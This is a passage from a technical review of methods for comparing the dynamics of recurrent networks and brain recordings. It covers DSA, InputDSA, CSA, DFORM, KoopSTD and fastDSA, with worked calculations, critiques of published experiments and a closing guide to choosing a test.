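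With one variable, more noise only multiplies the recording by a constant, which whitening removes. With two variables, noise can also be correlated between them, and whitening doesn't cancel the effect of that correlation. An original calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let

x(t+1) = Dx(t) + ε(t), with D = diag(0.9, 0.5),

where each coordinate of the noise ε has variance 1 and the correlation between the two is ρ. The stationary covariance P has to satisfy P = DPD + Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. Solving this entry by entry gives

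P₁₁ = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, P₂₂ = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, P₁₂ = ρ/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82ρ.

The correlation between the two coordinates of x is therefore c = 0.686ρ. With one copy of the measurements, the whitened fit is

A = P^(−1/2) D P^(1/2).

If ρ = 0, P is diagonal and A is D itself. Otherwise A still has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, but its eigenvectors are no longer perpendicular. Putting A into the formula for 2 × 2 matrices from the section on comparing matrices gives its distance from D as

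d = 0.4 √(s(s − 1)), where s = 1/√(1 − c²),

and 0.4 is the gap between the eigenvalues.

| Correlation ρ of the noise | Correlation c of the activity | DSA distance from the system with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.618 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.287 |

If the noise stays uncorrelated and the eigenvalues change to 0.95 and 0.3, the distance is 0.206. So changing only the noise correlation from 0 to 0.9 produces a larger distance than halving the slower rate at which activity decays and nearly doubling the faster one. Two brain areas could differ in noise correlation just because one receives more shared input from elsewhere.

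There are two ways to check whether noise is responsible. The first is to compare only the eigenvalues, which gives a distance of 0 between the two noise conditions but still gives 0.206 for the change of rates. The second is to fit the matrix in the original coordinates, without whitening. Least squares then returns D in both noise conditions, so the distance is again 0. This second check works only if the channels of the two recordings have comparable scales, because remixing the channels changes the DSA distance when the data aren't whitened. The noise difference might still matter in some research, such as a study of how networks amplify fluctuations.

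A large causal transport distance is evidence that two networks' trajectories have different statistics, but not necessarily that the networks have different mechanisms. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues designed the distance to be sensitive to noise, and it separated the single-variable systems that differed only in noise level.

### The same cycle at another speed

Suppose two networks go round the same cycle, one by 0.2 radians per step and the other by 0.3. They are orbitally equivalent. The fitted matrices are rotations, and the DSA distance between rotations by θ and θ′ is

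2√2 sin(|θ − θ′|/2),

which is 0.141 here. A researcher who asks only whether both networks contain a limit cycle should ignore this distance, while one who studies the timing of movements should not.

The size of the distance also depends on how the recording represents the cycle. If both recordings include the second and third harmonics and the fit has rank 6, the fitted rotations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 radians for the slow network and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the fast one. The best alignment pairs them in order, and the distance rises to 0.53 (from 5.7 to 12.4 degrees in angular terms), although the ratio of the speeds is unchanged.

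Unequal sampling has the same effect (see the section on fitting). If a cycle advances by 0.1 radians per millisecond, the distance between a recording sampled every 2 milliseconds and one sampled every 3 is 0.141. The two recordings need the same sampling interval, binning and smoothing.

A uniform difference in speed leaves a pattern in the eigenvalues. If the second system runs q times as fast, each eigenvalue λ becomes λ^q, so all the logarithms change by the same factor. Running a system with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 at 1.5 times its speed gives 0.854 and 0.354, and both logarithms are 1.5 times as large as before. For the change from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.3, the factors are 0.49 and 1.74, so no single change of speed explains it. (With complex eigenvalues, the sampling has to be fast enough that no rotation exceeds half a turn per step, or the logarithm is ambiguous.)

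If the factors agree, one can resample the faster recording to match the slower one and compute the distance again. This works only if the ratio of speeds is constant. Orbital equivalence also allows one network to slow down in some parts of state space and not in others, and resampling at regular intervals can't correct for that.

### Separating the network from its input

An RNN's activity reflects both its recurrent connections and whatever comes in from outside, and standard DSA fits one matrix to the combination. Take one unit that keeps half its activity at each step:

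x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t).

If u is white noise, the fit with one copy is 0.5. If u instead changes slowly, keeping 0.9 of its own value at each step and adding fresh noise, the fit becomes

(0.5 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.966.

The distance between two recordings of the same unit is 0.47. Adding delays doesn't solve the problem, because the fit then yields both 0.5 and 0.9 as eigenvalues of the network.

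InputDSA, introduced in the section on comparing matrices, deals with this by fitting an input matrix B alongside the recurrent matrix A. For the unit above, regressing on x and u together gives 0.5 under either input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, point out that this regression goes wrong when part of the network is unrecorded, as is nearly always true in a brain. An input to an unrecorded unit affects the recorded units a few steps later. An ordinary regression on delayed copies of activity and input attributes some of this delayed effect to B, although it belongs to the recurrent dynamics. They therefore use *subspace identification*, a technique from control theory. It estimates a hidden state from past activity and inputs, then fits A and B to that state.

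They tested this on simulated nonlinear networks with 20 units, of which they recorded two. Two recurrent matrices and two input matrices gave four combinations, and each combination ran four times with different inputs. The *silhouette score* measures how well the distances group the runs that share a matrix. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 if there is no grouping. One set of simulations gave these scores:

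| Fit | Grouping by recurrent matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Activity only, as in standard DSA | 0.60 | not available |
| Activity and input, ordinary regression | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Activity and input, subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also performed better over 100 repetitions, and its advantage in grouping by input matrix persisted up to networks of 1,000 units with two units recorded. But all the inputs in this test were the same kind of smoothed random noise, so the simulations don't test standard DSA where it is most misleading, when two networks receive inputs with different statistics. The two recurrent matrices were also fairly easy to tell apart, since Huang and colleagues scaled the matrices' largest eigenvalues to 0.92 and 0.82.

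### Reinforcement-learning agents and rats

In the first of two applications in their 2025 preprint, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks by reinforcement learning to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind, using only the local odour concentration and wind direction. They compared the five best networks, which found the source in 20% to 65% of 200 test episodes, with the five worst, which never found it.

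The input-driven part of the dynamics was significantly more similar among the best agents than among the worst, and it separated the two groups. The recurrent part didn't differ significantly. The singular values of B also fell off more slowly in the best agents, so their inputs affected more directions of activity. Huang and colleagues conclude that success on this task depends heavily on responding quickly to wind and odour.

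That may be right, but each agent's movements determine what it senses next. An agent that never finds the source probably encounters less odour, or encounters it in a different pattern. The matrix B can change with the range of inputs because it is a linear summary of a nonlinear network, and it is poorly determined when an input hardly varies. The large distances among the worst agents could therefore reflect differences in their mechanisms or in the inputs they received. Playing the same recorded sequence of odour and wind to all ten agents would separate these explanations, and it would be easy because the networks are artificial.

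The second application uses recordings from rats that listened to clicks on their left and right and turned towards the side with more clicks. The full dataset covers 12 rats and 115 daily sessions, with a median of 327 neurons per session. Huang and colleagues analysed the four rats with more than 20 sessions each. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins, smoothed the counts, reduced the activity to three dimensions and used the number of clicks on each side as the input. They then compared activity before and after the estimated moment when the rat committed to a choice.

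Both matrices changed across that moment. Afterwards the recurrent part was stronger and longer-lasting, and the input-driven part was weaker. This fits the proposal, from the original study of these recordings, that a rat stops listening once it has decided. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues compared two halves of the data from the same period to show how much the estimated matrices differ through sampling error alone.

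The result is weaker as independent confirmation because the moment of commitment is inferred from the neural activity itself. The preprint's figure marks that moment where the average trajectory bends most sharply, so the fit should change somewhat there anyway. A control could split each trial at another moment where the trajectory bends about as sharply, or split trials with later commitment at the same delay after the clicks begin.

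### When nobody recorded the input

In most brain recordings the true input to an area is unknown, so researchers substitute something they can measure, such as the stimulus or the animal's behaviour. In their preprint, Huang and colleagues tested such substitutes by corrupting the inputs to their simulated networks in ten ways, including added noise, smoothing and missing samples. The distances computed with the corrupted inputs mostly had a correlation above 0.75 with those computed with the true inputs, even when the error was nearly as large as the input itself.

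In networks trained to reach for targets, the distances between recurrent matrices stayed strongly correlated with the original ones even when Huang and colleagues replaced the input with random numbers. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the input may have made little difference to these distances in the first place. In that case, the result is little evidence of robustness on tasks where the input matters. An error that shifts all the distances together also wouldn't lower the correlation. One such error, described in their appendix, occurs when noise in the recorded input shrinks B towards zero and the eigenvalues of A grow to account for the activity that B no longer explains.

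Without any record of the input, some questions have no answer. Consider two units:

- The first keeps 0.5 of its activity at each step, and its input keeps 0.9 of its value.
- The second keeps 0.9 of its activity, and its input keeps 0.5 of its value.

Both produce activity that follows x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.45x(t−1) + white noise. When their noise levels are matched, their recordings have the same statistics, and the DSA distance between them is 0 at any number of delays. But changing only the first unit's input produced a distance of 0.47 between its activity under the two inputs. So without knowing the input, we can't attribute a large or small distance to the recurrent connections.

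Even a complete record of the input may not help if the input depends on the activity. If x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) and the environment always returns u(t) = −0.4x(t), the recorded activity follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and regression can't separate the network's contribution to the decay from the feedback's. The remedy is to perturb the input independently of the activity, for example with random electrical or optical stimulation. Huang and colleagues list this case among the method's limits, along with inputs that multiply activity instead of adding to it.

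### Controls that use a single network

The most direct way to judge a large distance between two networks is to compare it with the distance between two halves of one network's trials. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues generated three batches of 60 trajectories for each of ten text prompts with each of two image-generating diffusion models. With 9 delays and rank 10, the DSA distances between batches from the same prompt were not visibly smaller than those between prompts, but the causal transport distances were. In such a case, a large DSA distance between two prompts isn't evidence that they lead to different dynamics.

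The next control is to measure the DSA distance between a network's activity and the same activity passed through a known nonlinear function. In a network with tanh units, the tanh itself can serve as this function. The values before and after it determine each other, so their dynamics are smoothly conjugate, and any DSA distance between them comes from the readout. ReLU doesn't work for this because it turns all negative values into 0 and so loses information. For brain data, the function should resemble the distortions that the recording method could introduce, such as saturation of the signal at high firing rates.

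The same kind of distortion in a readout can account for a large distance in one network and almost none in another, so its effect has to be measured for each network. The bent circle in the section on fitting lay 45 degrees from the flat one. But for a noisy unit whose activity x is normally distributed with variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, replacing x by x + 0.3x³ changes the one-copy fit only from 0.90 to 0.88.

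In an artificial network, an experimenter can test the effect of noise by keeping the weights and input fixed and varying the noise's correlations between units while holding its total variance constant. In a brain recording, the experimenter can't control the noise but can roughly estimate its effect by fitting a linear model in the original coordinates, then simulating it with the estimated noise and again with randomly rotated versions of that noise. The distances between these simulations show how much noise alone could contribute to the measured distance.

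If the distance between two networks exceeds the largest distance in these controls, the tested readouts and noise are unlikely to explain it. It's best to change the readout and the noise together in at least some runs, since two recordings may well differ in both and the combined effect can exceed the effect of either alone.

All of this has to be repeated over a range of delays and ranks. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by prediction on held-out data. They divide the model's average error by the error of predicting no change, so a value below 1 means that the model predicts better than this baseline. They also penalise the number of entries in the fitted matrix, to discourage a rank that is too high. This is a reasonable start, but the best settings for prediction need not be the best for telling two mechanisms apart.

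Raw distances at different ranks are not comparable either, as the cycle whose distance rose from 0.141 to 0.53 showed. Instead, one should compare the distance between the networks with the single-network controls at each setting. If the distance exceeds the controls over most of the grid, the choice of settings matters little. A difference that appears in only a few places may still be real, since some mechanisms are visible only with a long enough delay window. In that case, one can choose the settings on simulated networks with known mechanisms, fix them, and apply them once to the networks in question.

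## Choosing a second test for conjugacy

DSA does not construct a map between two state spaces, so a claim of conjugacy needs support from another method. Some methods search for the map, while others compare quantities that every smooth conjugacy preserves. The choice also depends on access, because some methods work from recordings and others require evaluating the network's equations at states the user chooses.

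### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues designed conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA) to replace DSA's search over rotations and reflections. The user supplies a family of candidate maps h between the state spaces. Each candidate induces a *composition operator* C, which turns an observable v of the second system into an observable of the first:

(Cv)(x) = v(h(x)).

Translating v means using h to map the state x into the second system and measuring v there. If h is a conjugacy, translating v and then advancing it one step gives the same result as advancing it first.

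Composition operators are a small subset of the linear operators because they preserve products, as noted for the coin and die systems: (uv)(h(x)) = u(h(x))v(h(x)). They also leave constants unchanged. Godara and colleagues give an example of an operator that does not. On the interval from −1 to 1, it swaps the observables 1/√2 and √(3/2)·x, which have length 1 and are perpendicular. The swap is orthogonal, so DSA's alignment step allows it, but no map of states can turn a constant into something that varies with x.

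Most composition operators are not orthogonal either, as the section on comparing matrices noted. Under ordinary volume, the operator is orthogonal only if h preserves volume everywhere (|det Dh| = 1). The map x + θ sin(πx) has slope 1 + θπ cos(πx), so it stretches one part of the interval and compresses another unless θ = 0. The reflection h(x) = −x preserves volume, and its composition operator keeps even powers of x and reverses the sign of odd ones.

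To run CSA, the user chooses a list of observables for each system, Φ and Ψ, and fits the matrices F and G that advance them by one step. For each candidate h, least squares finds the matrix P that best predicts Ψ(h(x)) from Φ(x) over a grid of states x. The score is the smallest value over all candidates of

‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖.

P can be rectangular, so the two lists may differ in length and neither matrix needs padding.

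The halving map from the first section gives an original example. Let Φ(x) = (x, x²), so F = diag(0.5, 0.25). Let the second system be the halving map in the coordinate y = x + x² for x ≥ 0, observed through y and its next value. Then G has rows (0, 1) and (−0.125, 0.75), while P has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.25). Both PF and GP have rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.0625), so the CSA score is 0. The best orthogonal alignment of F and G leaves a distance of 1.02. (Whitening corresponding recordings would remove that distance, because the two lists span the same functions of the state.)

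In the logistic map experiment with two different dictionaries, CSA's distances correlated at 0.977 with its reference distances, compared with 0.671 for DSA. CSA also recovered the distortion when the maps were in different coordinates, and its average estimate of θ followed the true value. For the distorted contractions, CSA's score never exceeded about 0.08, and for one fixed distortion it stayed near 0.02 at every rank from 5 to 99.

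These are good results, but Godara and colleagues tested only one-dimensional systems and always gave CSA a family of candidate maps that contained the true one. They suggest invertible neural networks as candidates for larger systems but don't test them. The contraction experiment also reports scores only for conjugate pairs, so readers can't judge how small 0.08 is by comparing it with the score for a contraction at another rate.

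A more flexible family can make the score meaningless. Compare x → 0.9x with y → 2y on the real line, using a constant and the state itself as the observables of each. One system decays and the other grows, so they are not conjugate. For the candidate h(x) = εx, P is diag(1, ε) and the score is

1.1ε/√(1 + ε²).

This score is 0.78 for ε = 1, 0.11 for ε = 0.1 and 0.011 for ε = 0.01. It falls because h squeezes everything towards the fixed point, which leaves only the constants to compare, and constants always match. Scoring the same h in the opposite direction gives 1.09 for ε = 0.1. If we keep the larger of the two scores for each h, the result is at least 0.78 for every ε.

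The two directions can also differ when the systems are truly conjugate. For the contractions, let u be the deviation from the fixed point. Only the distorted recording contains u³ and higher powers of u. Predicting u³ from u alone gives a multiple of u, which decays at the wrong rate, so the residual isn't zero even with the correct h. This probably contributes to CSA's small nonzero scores on the contractions. The opposite direction doesn't have this error because the distorted system's observables include u.

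CSA isn't a metric, as Godara and colleagues acknowledge. The published version for delayed recordings also uses the update rules of both systems, since it has to generate a delay vector from every state on the grid. Someone with that much access can test a candidate map without any observables by computing

√( Σ‖h(f(x)) − g(h(x))‖² / Σ‖h(x) − m‖² )

over states that played no part in choosing h, where m is the mean of h(x). This compares stepping and then translating with translating and then stepping. In the example of decay and growth, it gives 1.1 for every ε if the states are symmetric about 0, so shrinking the map no longer helps.

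### DFORM, for networks with known equations

DFORM, the method in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, trains a neural network to find the map. It applies to continuous-time systems, which assign a velocity to every state. A smooth map φ with a smooth inverse turns the velocity f(x) at x into the velocity Dφ(x)f(x) at φ(x). Chen and colleagues train φ to match the direction of this velocity to that of g(φ(x)), the second system's velocity at the same point.

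The map φ is an invertible linear map with a shift, followed by a curved deformation. A small neural network defines a velocity at each point, and the deformation moves points along these velocities for one unit of time. Running the motion backwards gives the inverse. Training fits the linear part first, then both parts together. The final score, *orbital similarity*, is the average cosine of the angle between matched velocities, taken in whichever state space gives the smaller average. A perfect match scores 1.

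By default, DFORM rescales every velocity to length 1, so it ignores speed and tests for smooth orbital equivalence. An option in the code turns off the rescaling, and a perfect match then requires smooth conjugacy. Chen and colleagues recommend this option for slow manifolds and continuous attractors, such as lines of fixed points, where speed matters.

Chen and colleagues compared a bounded line attractor with four perturbed versions, two with one stable fixed point and two with two stable fixed points. Under the default setting, DFORM matched the systems within each perturbed pair almost perfectly, but the line attractor also scored as quite similar to both pairs. Though Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because the systems behave alike, it makes the default score a poor test of whether a memory network stores a bit on a line or in two separate states.

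DFORM needs velocities at chosen states but no simulated trajectories, so it suits artificial networks and models fitted to data. It handles constant inputs but has difficulty with inputs that vary continuously. The two systems must have state spaces of the same dimension, so DFORM can't directly compare a 50-unit plain network with a 50-unit LSTM. Training on two 100-dimensional systems took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

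With a linear φ, linearly related systems of up to 128 dimensions scored above 0.95. For two Van der Pol oscillators whose limit cycles have different shapes, allowing a nonlinear φ raised the alignment from 0.904 to 0.971. Linear systems that were only topologically equivalent mostly scored above 0.8 with a linear φ, and Chen and colleagues report that non-equivalent systems usually score lower.

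A cut-off of 0.8 can't be carried over to other networks, because the average score depends on where the user samples states. For example, ẋ = −x has one stable fixed point, while ẏ = y − y³ has two. For any φ, the first system's mapped velocities all point towards a single point. The best φ puts that point at y = 1, so that the two systems' directions are opposed only between −1 and 0. The average score is then 0.5 if y is sampled uniformly between −2 and 2. It rises to 0.9 if y is sampled uniformly between −10 and 10, which is above the cut-off even though the systems have different numbers of attractors. It is safer to sample the states that the networks visit, as Chen and colleagues advise for models fitted to data, and to check the match near each fixed point separately.

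Chen and colleagues' test on brain imaging used 30 models, each with 100 units, one for each brain region, and each fitted to one person's resting brain activity. They aligned each model linearly with a two-dimensional template containing a stable limit cycle, rather than comparing the models with one another. The model and template do not need to have the same dimension, because the score uses only two of the transformed model's coordinates.

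Models that had a stable limit cycle in simulations scored high and most others scored low, with a boundary at around 0.8. Some models without a limit cycle also scored high, which Chen and colleagues attribute to similar geometry. The result therefore supports using DFORM to find candidate limit cycles in fitted models, but simulations would still be needed to confirm each one. It doesn't test whether DFORM can establish that two people's models are conjugate.

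### Comparing reliable eigenvalues

When only recordings are available, comparing eigenvalues avoids the search for the conjugacy h. The theorem by Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues on principal eigenvalues supports this comparison for systems that settle at a fixed point.

Restricting the comparison to principal eigenvalues can correct a large DSA distance. In the earlier calculation for the contraction with r = 0.8, the whole distance came from one extra eigenvalue, 0.512, in the distorted recording. Since 0.512 is 0.8³, it may be a product of the eigenvalue 0.8 with itself rather than a second principal eigenvalue. Dropping it makes the two lists of eigenvalues equal.

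Dropping 0.512 would be wrong if the network contained a second, independent process with that eigenvalue. In clean data, we can check for this by evaluating both fitted eigenfunctions along the recorded trajectories and plotting the second against the first. If the second is the cube of the first, the points lie on a single cubic curve. If the two processes are independent, trajectories with different starting states fall on different curves.

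A fitted matrix also contains eigenvalues that belong to neither category. *KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter for them and a step that separates fast from slow activity. The separation step comes first and uses a short-time Fourier transform, which measures the strength and phase of each frequency in successive windows of the recording. The method then fits a linear model to the main components, removes eigenvalues with large residuals and compares the remaining spectra.

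Zhang and colleagues list rotation, renumbering and uniform scaling of the channels as changes the method ignores, none of which is a nonlinear change of coordinates. Each short-time Fourier coefficient is a weighted sum of the samples in its window, so the transform adds no nonlinear observables unless one takes magnitudes. The limits on what a linear fit can recover therefore still apply.

Zhang and colleagues tested the distances on recordings from the Lorenz system at different parameter values, noisy decision models and recurrent networks trained on the flip-flop task. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the distances grouped recordings by their dynamics, and report an advantage over existing measures. Good grouping is useful, but it doesn't test for conjugacy. A chaotic Lorenz recording has no non-constant eigenfunctions to recover, so the distance between two such recordings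 can't come from a difference in their true Koopman eigenvalues.

The method's applications are further from conjugacy because their results don't depend on a change of coordinates between two known systems. The method grouped areas of the auditory cortex in a way that matched their anatomy, and it showed that the hidden states of larger language models had more coherent dynamics than those of smaller ones.

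Filtering by residual also favours slow processes when a network is noisy. For stationary whitened data, an eigenvalue λ has a residual of √(1 − |λ|²), as shown in the section on fitting. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore removes every eigenvalue with magnitude below 0.954, including those of genuine processes that halve in fewer than about 15 steps. Two networks that differ only in their fast dynamics could then look the same. It is better to compare each residual with the one expected from noise, which repeated trials from the same state can help to estimate.

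Another option is to improve the observables instead of discarding eigenvalues afterwards. Coote and Colbrook (2026), in *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation*, train neural networks to produce observables with small residuals, because accurate prediction of the next measurement doesn't guarantee accurate eigenvalues. This could make the compared eigenvalues more accurate, but equal eigenvalues would still imply conjugacy only under the conditions in the section on choosing an equivalence.

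Glaz (2024) describes an earlier method for measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate. It looks for a *commuter*, a function h that satisfies h∘f = g∘h but may be discontinuous or have no inverse. If h is continuous with a continuous inverse, the systems are topologically conjugate. Otherwise, the defects of h measure how dissimilar the systems are. For example, the map 1/x that carried halving onto doubling is a commuter whose defect is its discontinuity at 0.

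The earlier method did not address how to compute commuters from data at scale, or how to score two systems when no commuter can be found. As Glaz explains, these gaps make Koopman operators attractive, and they have led to several *pseudometrics*. A pseudometric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it may give distance 0 to different systems. One that compares Koopman operators only up to a length-preserving change of basis must give distance 0 to the coin and die systems, which are not conjugate. A score of 0 from such a pseudometric therefore can't establish conjugacy, though a score reliably above 0 can be evidence against it.

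### What fastDSA changes

FastDSA is the natural choice for repeating a DSA analysis on many networks, but it isn't an independent test of conjugacy. Behrad and colleagues keep DSA's objective and optimize over the same set of orthogonal matrices. If both methods use the same fitted matrices and search exactly over rotations and reflections, fastDSA is invariant to exactly the same changes as DSA.

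Its three solvers find the minimum differently. The first minimizes the squared difference between A and CBCᵀ plus the penalty λ‖CᵀC − I‖², then replaces C with the nearest orthogonal matrix. The second keeps C orthogonal throughout. The third, Landing, is the preferred solver from the section on comparing matrices.

If C is only nearly orthogonal, Cᵀ differs from C⁻¹, so CBCᵀ can have different eigenvalues from B. For example, rotations and reflections can't change A = 0.9I or B = 0.5I, so the difference should stay at 0.4 per dimension. But a calculation done for this report shows that with λ = 1, the penalised search enlarges B to 0.58I, which reduces the difference to 0.32. Making C orthogonal at the end restores the 0.4. Before using a score, it is worth checking that CᵀC equals I to within rounding error.

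The automatic choice of rank has a larger effect on the result. Behrad and colleagues keep the singular values that exceed a multiple of the median, and the shape of the data table determines that multiple. The rule comes from random matrix theory and assumes that most singular values reflect noise. It recovered the correct rank of 3 for a Lorenz trajectory projected onto 128 channels with moderate noise. With delayed copies, it tended to pick a rank near the point where prediction error stopped falling quickly.

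The number of latent variables isn't generally the right rank for a Koopman fit, though, because one nonlinear variable can contribute many observables. The rule also overestimates the rank when there is very little noise, since the median then reflects the signal. In the test that turned a line attractor into a ring, the rule selected ranks of 156, 174, 68 and 29 at the four noise levels, from lowest to highest. A comparison across noise levels would therefore vary both the noise and the rank.

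For each pair of systems, fastDSA uses the larger of the two estimated ranks. The same network can therefore have a different fitted matrix in each comparison, so the triangle inequality is no longer guaranteed. *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis for Data-driven Quantification of Distance* lists failure of the triangle inequality among DSA's problems. The exact DSA distance satisfies the inequality for matrices of one size, but padding each pair separately can break it. For example, the 1 × 1 matrices 1 and −1 are at distance 2, but after padding, each is at distance 0.71 from diag(0.5, −0.5), and these two distances add up to only 1.41. Choosing one rank for the whole study, or padding every matrix to the same size before any comparison, avoids this problem.

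The speed-up is substantial, but its size is uncertain. Behrad and colleagues report a factor of about 15 for the bending ring in their results, but at least 150 for the same test in their discussion. They still choose the delays in a separate search, which they describe as computationally inefficient. The time saved is best used for repeated searches and the controls from the previous two sections.

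### Fixed points from the weights

When the weights are available, researchers can search for fixed points directly and answer some questions that they couldn't answer from any recording. The search holds the input constant, starts from many recorded states and adjusts each state s to minimise ‖f(s) − s‖², where f is the network's update rule. This finds saddles as well as stable states. Linearising f at each solution gives the eigenvalues there, and nudging the state, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did, shows which fixed points are connected.

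The two one-bit memories that produced identical recordings in the flip-flop section are a simple test case. In the two-state system, the search finds three fixed points, with slope 1.5 at the unstable one and 0 at the stable ones. In the line attractor, every starting state is already a fixed point, with slope 1. No invertible map can match three fixed points with infinitely many, so the systems aren't conjugate.

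The search may miss fixed points in a large network. Chen and colleagues note that two search methods found rather different sets of them. A difference between two networks in the number of fixed points found is therefore weak evidence against conjugacy until it appears consistently across several methods and many starting states. A known fixed point in one network should also prompt a targeted search for its counterpart in the other.

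Slow points can cause the opposite error. The rule x → 0.99x has one fixed point, but its squared step is below 10⁻⁶ everywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. A search with that tolerance would report a line of fixed points. Tightening the tolerance and running the network for several hundred steps from each reported point will show whether the activity stays there.

Saddle limit cycles are harder to find because their period is unknown and simulated activity moves away from them. DFORM's templates may help. Chen and colleagues hid a saddle limit cycle in an 18-dimensional system with no attractors and recovered it by aligning the system with a two-dimensional template. They had built the system from two independent parts and mixed them only by a rotation, so finding such a cycle in a trained network would probably be harder.

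### A guide by question and access

| Question | What one needs | Test to run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the networks have the same fixed points and connections? | The update rules | Fixed-point search, linearisation and nudged states | Missed fixed points, or slow points mistaken for them |
| Do they follow the same paths, ignoring speed? | Equations in continuous time and equal dimensions | DFORM with its default setting | A high average can hide a mismatch near a fixed point |
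| Are they smoothly conjugate? | Equations in continuous time and equal dimensions | DFORM with speed included, then a check of the learned map on new states | A failed search doesn't rule out a map |
| Does a particular kind of distortion relate them? | The update rules and a family of candidate maps | CSA in both directions, then the same check on new states | The family may omit the true map |
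| Do they settle at the same rates near one attractor? | Recordings of the return to that attractor | Principal eigenvalues, with residuals | Noise and products of eigenvalues |
| Which of many networks have similar linear fits? | Recordings with the same sampling interval | FastDSA at one common rank | The answer concerns the fits, not conjugacy |

For brain recordings, one can fit a recurrent network to each dataset and apply the tests that need equations to the fitted networks, as in the brain imaging study. Several networks may fit the same recording equally well, so one should repeat the fit from different starting weights. If networks fitted to the same animal fail the test when compared with each other, a failure between animals isn't evidence of different dynamics. Where possible, the experimenter should also disturb the activity and check that the fitted networks predict the response,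 since two mechanisms that agree on undisturbed recordings can respond differently to a disturbance.
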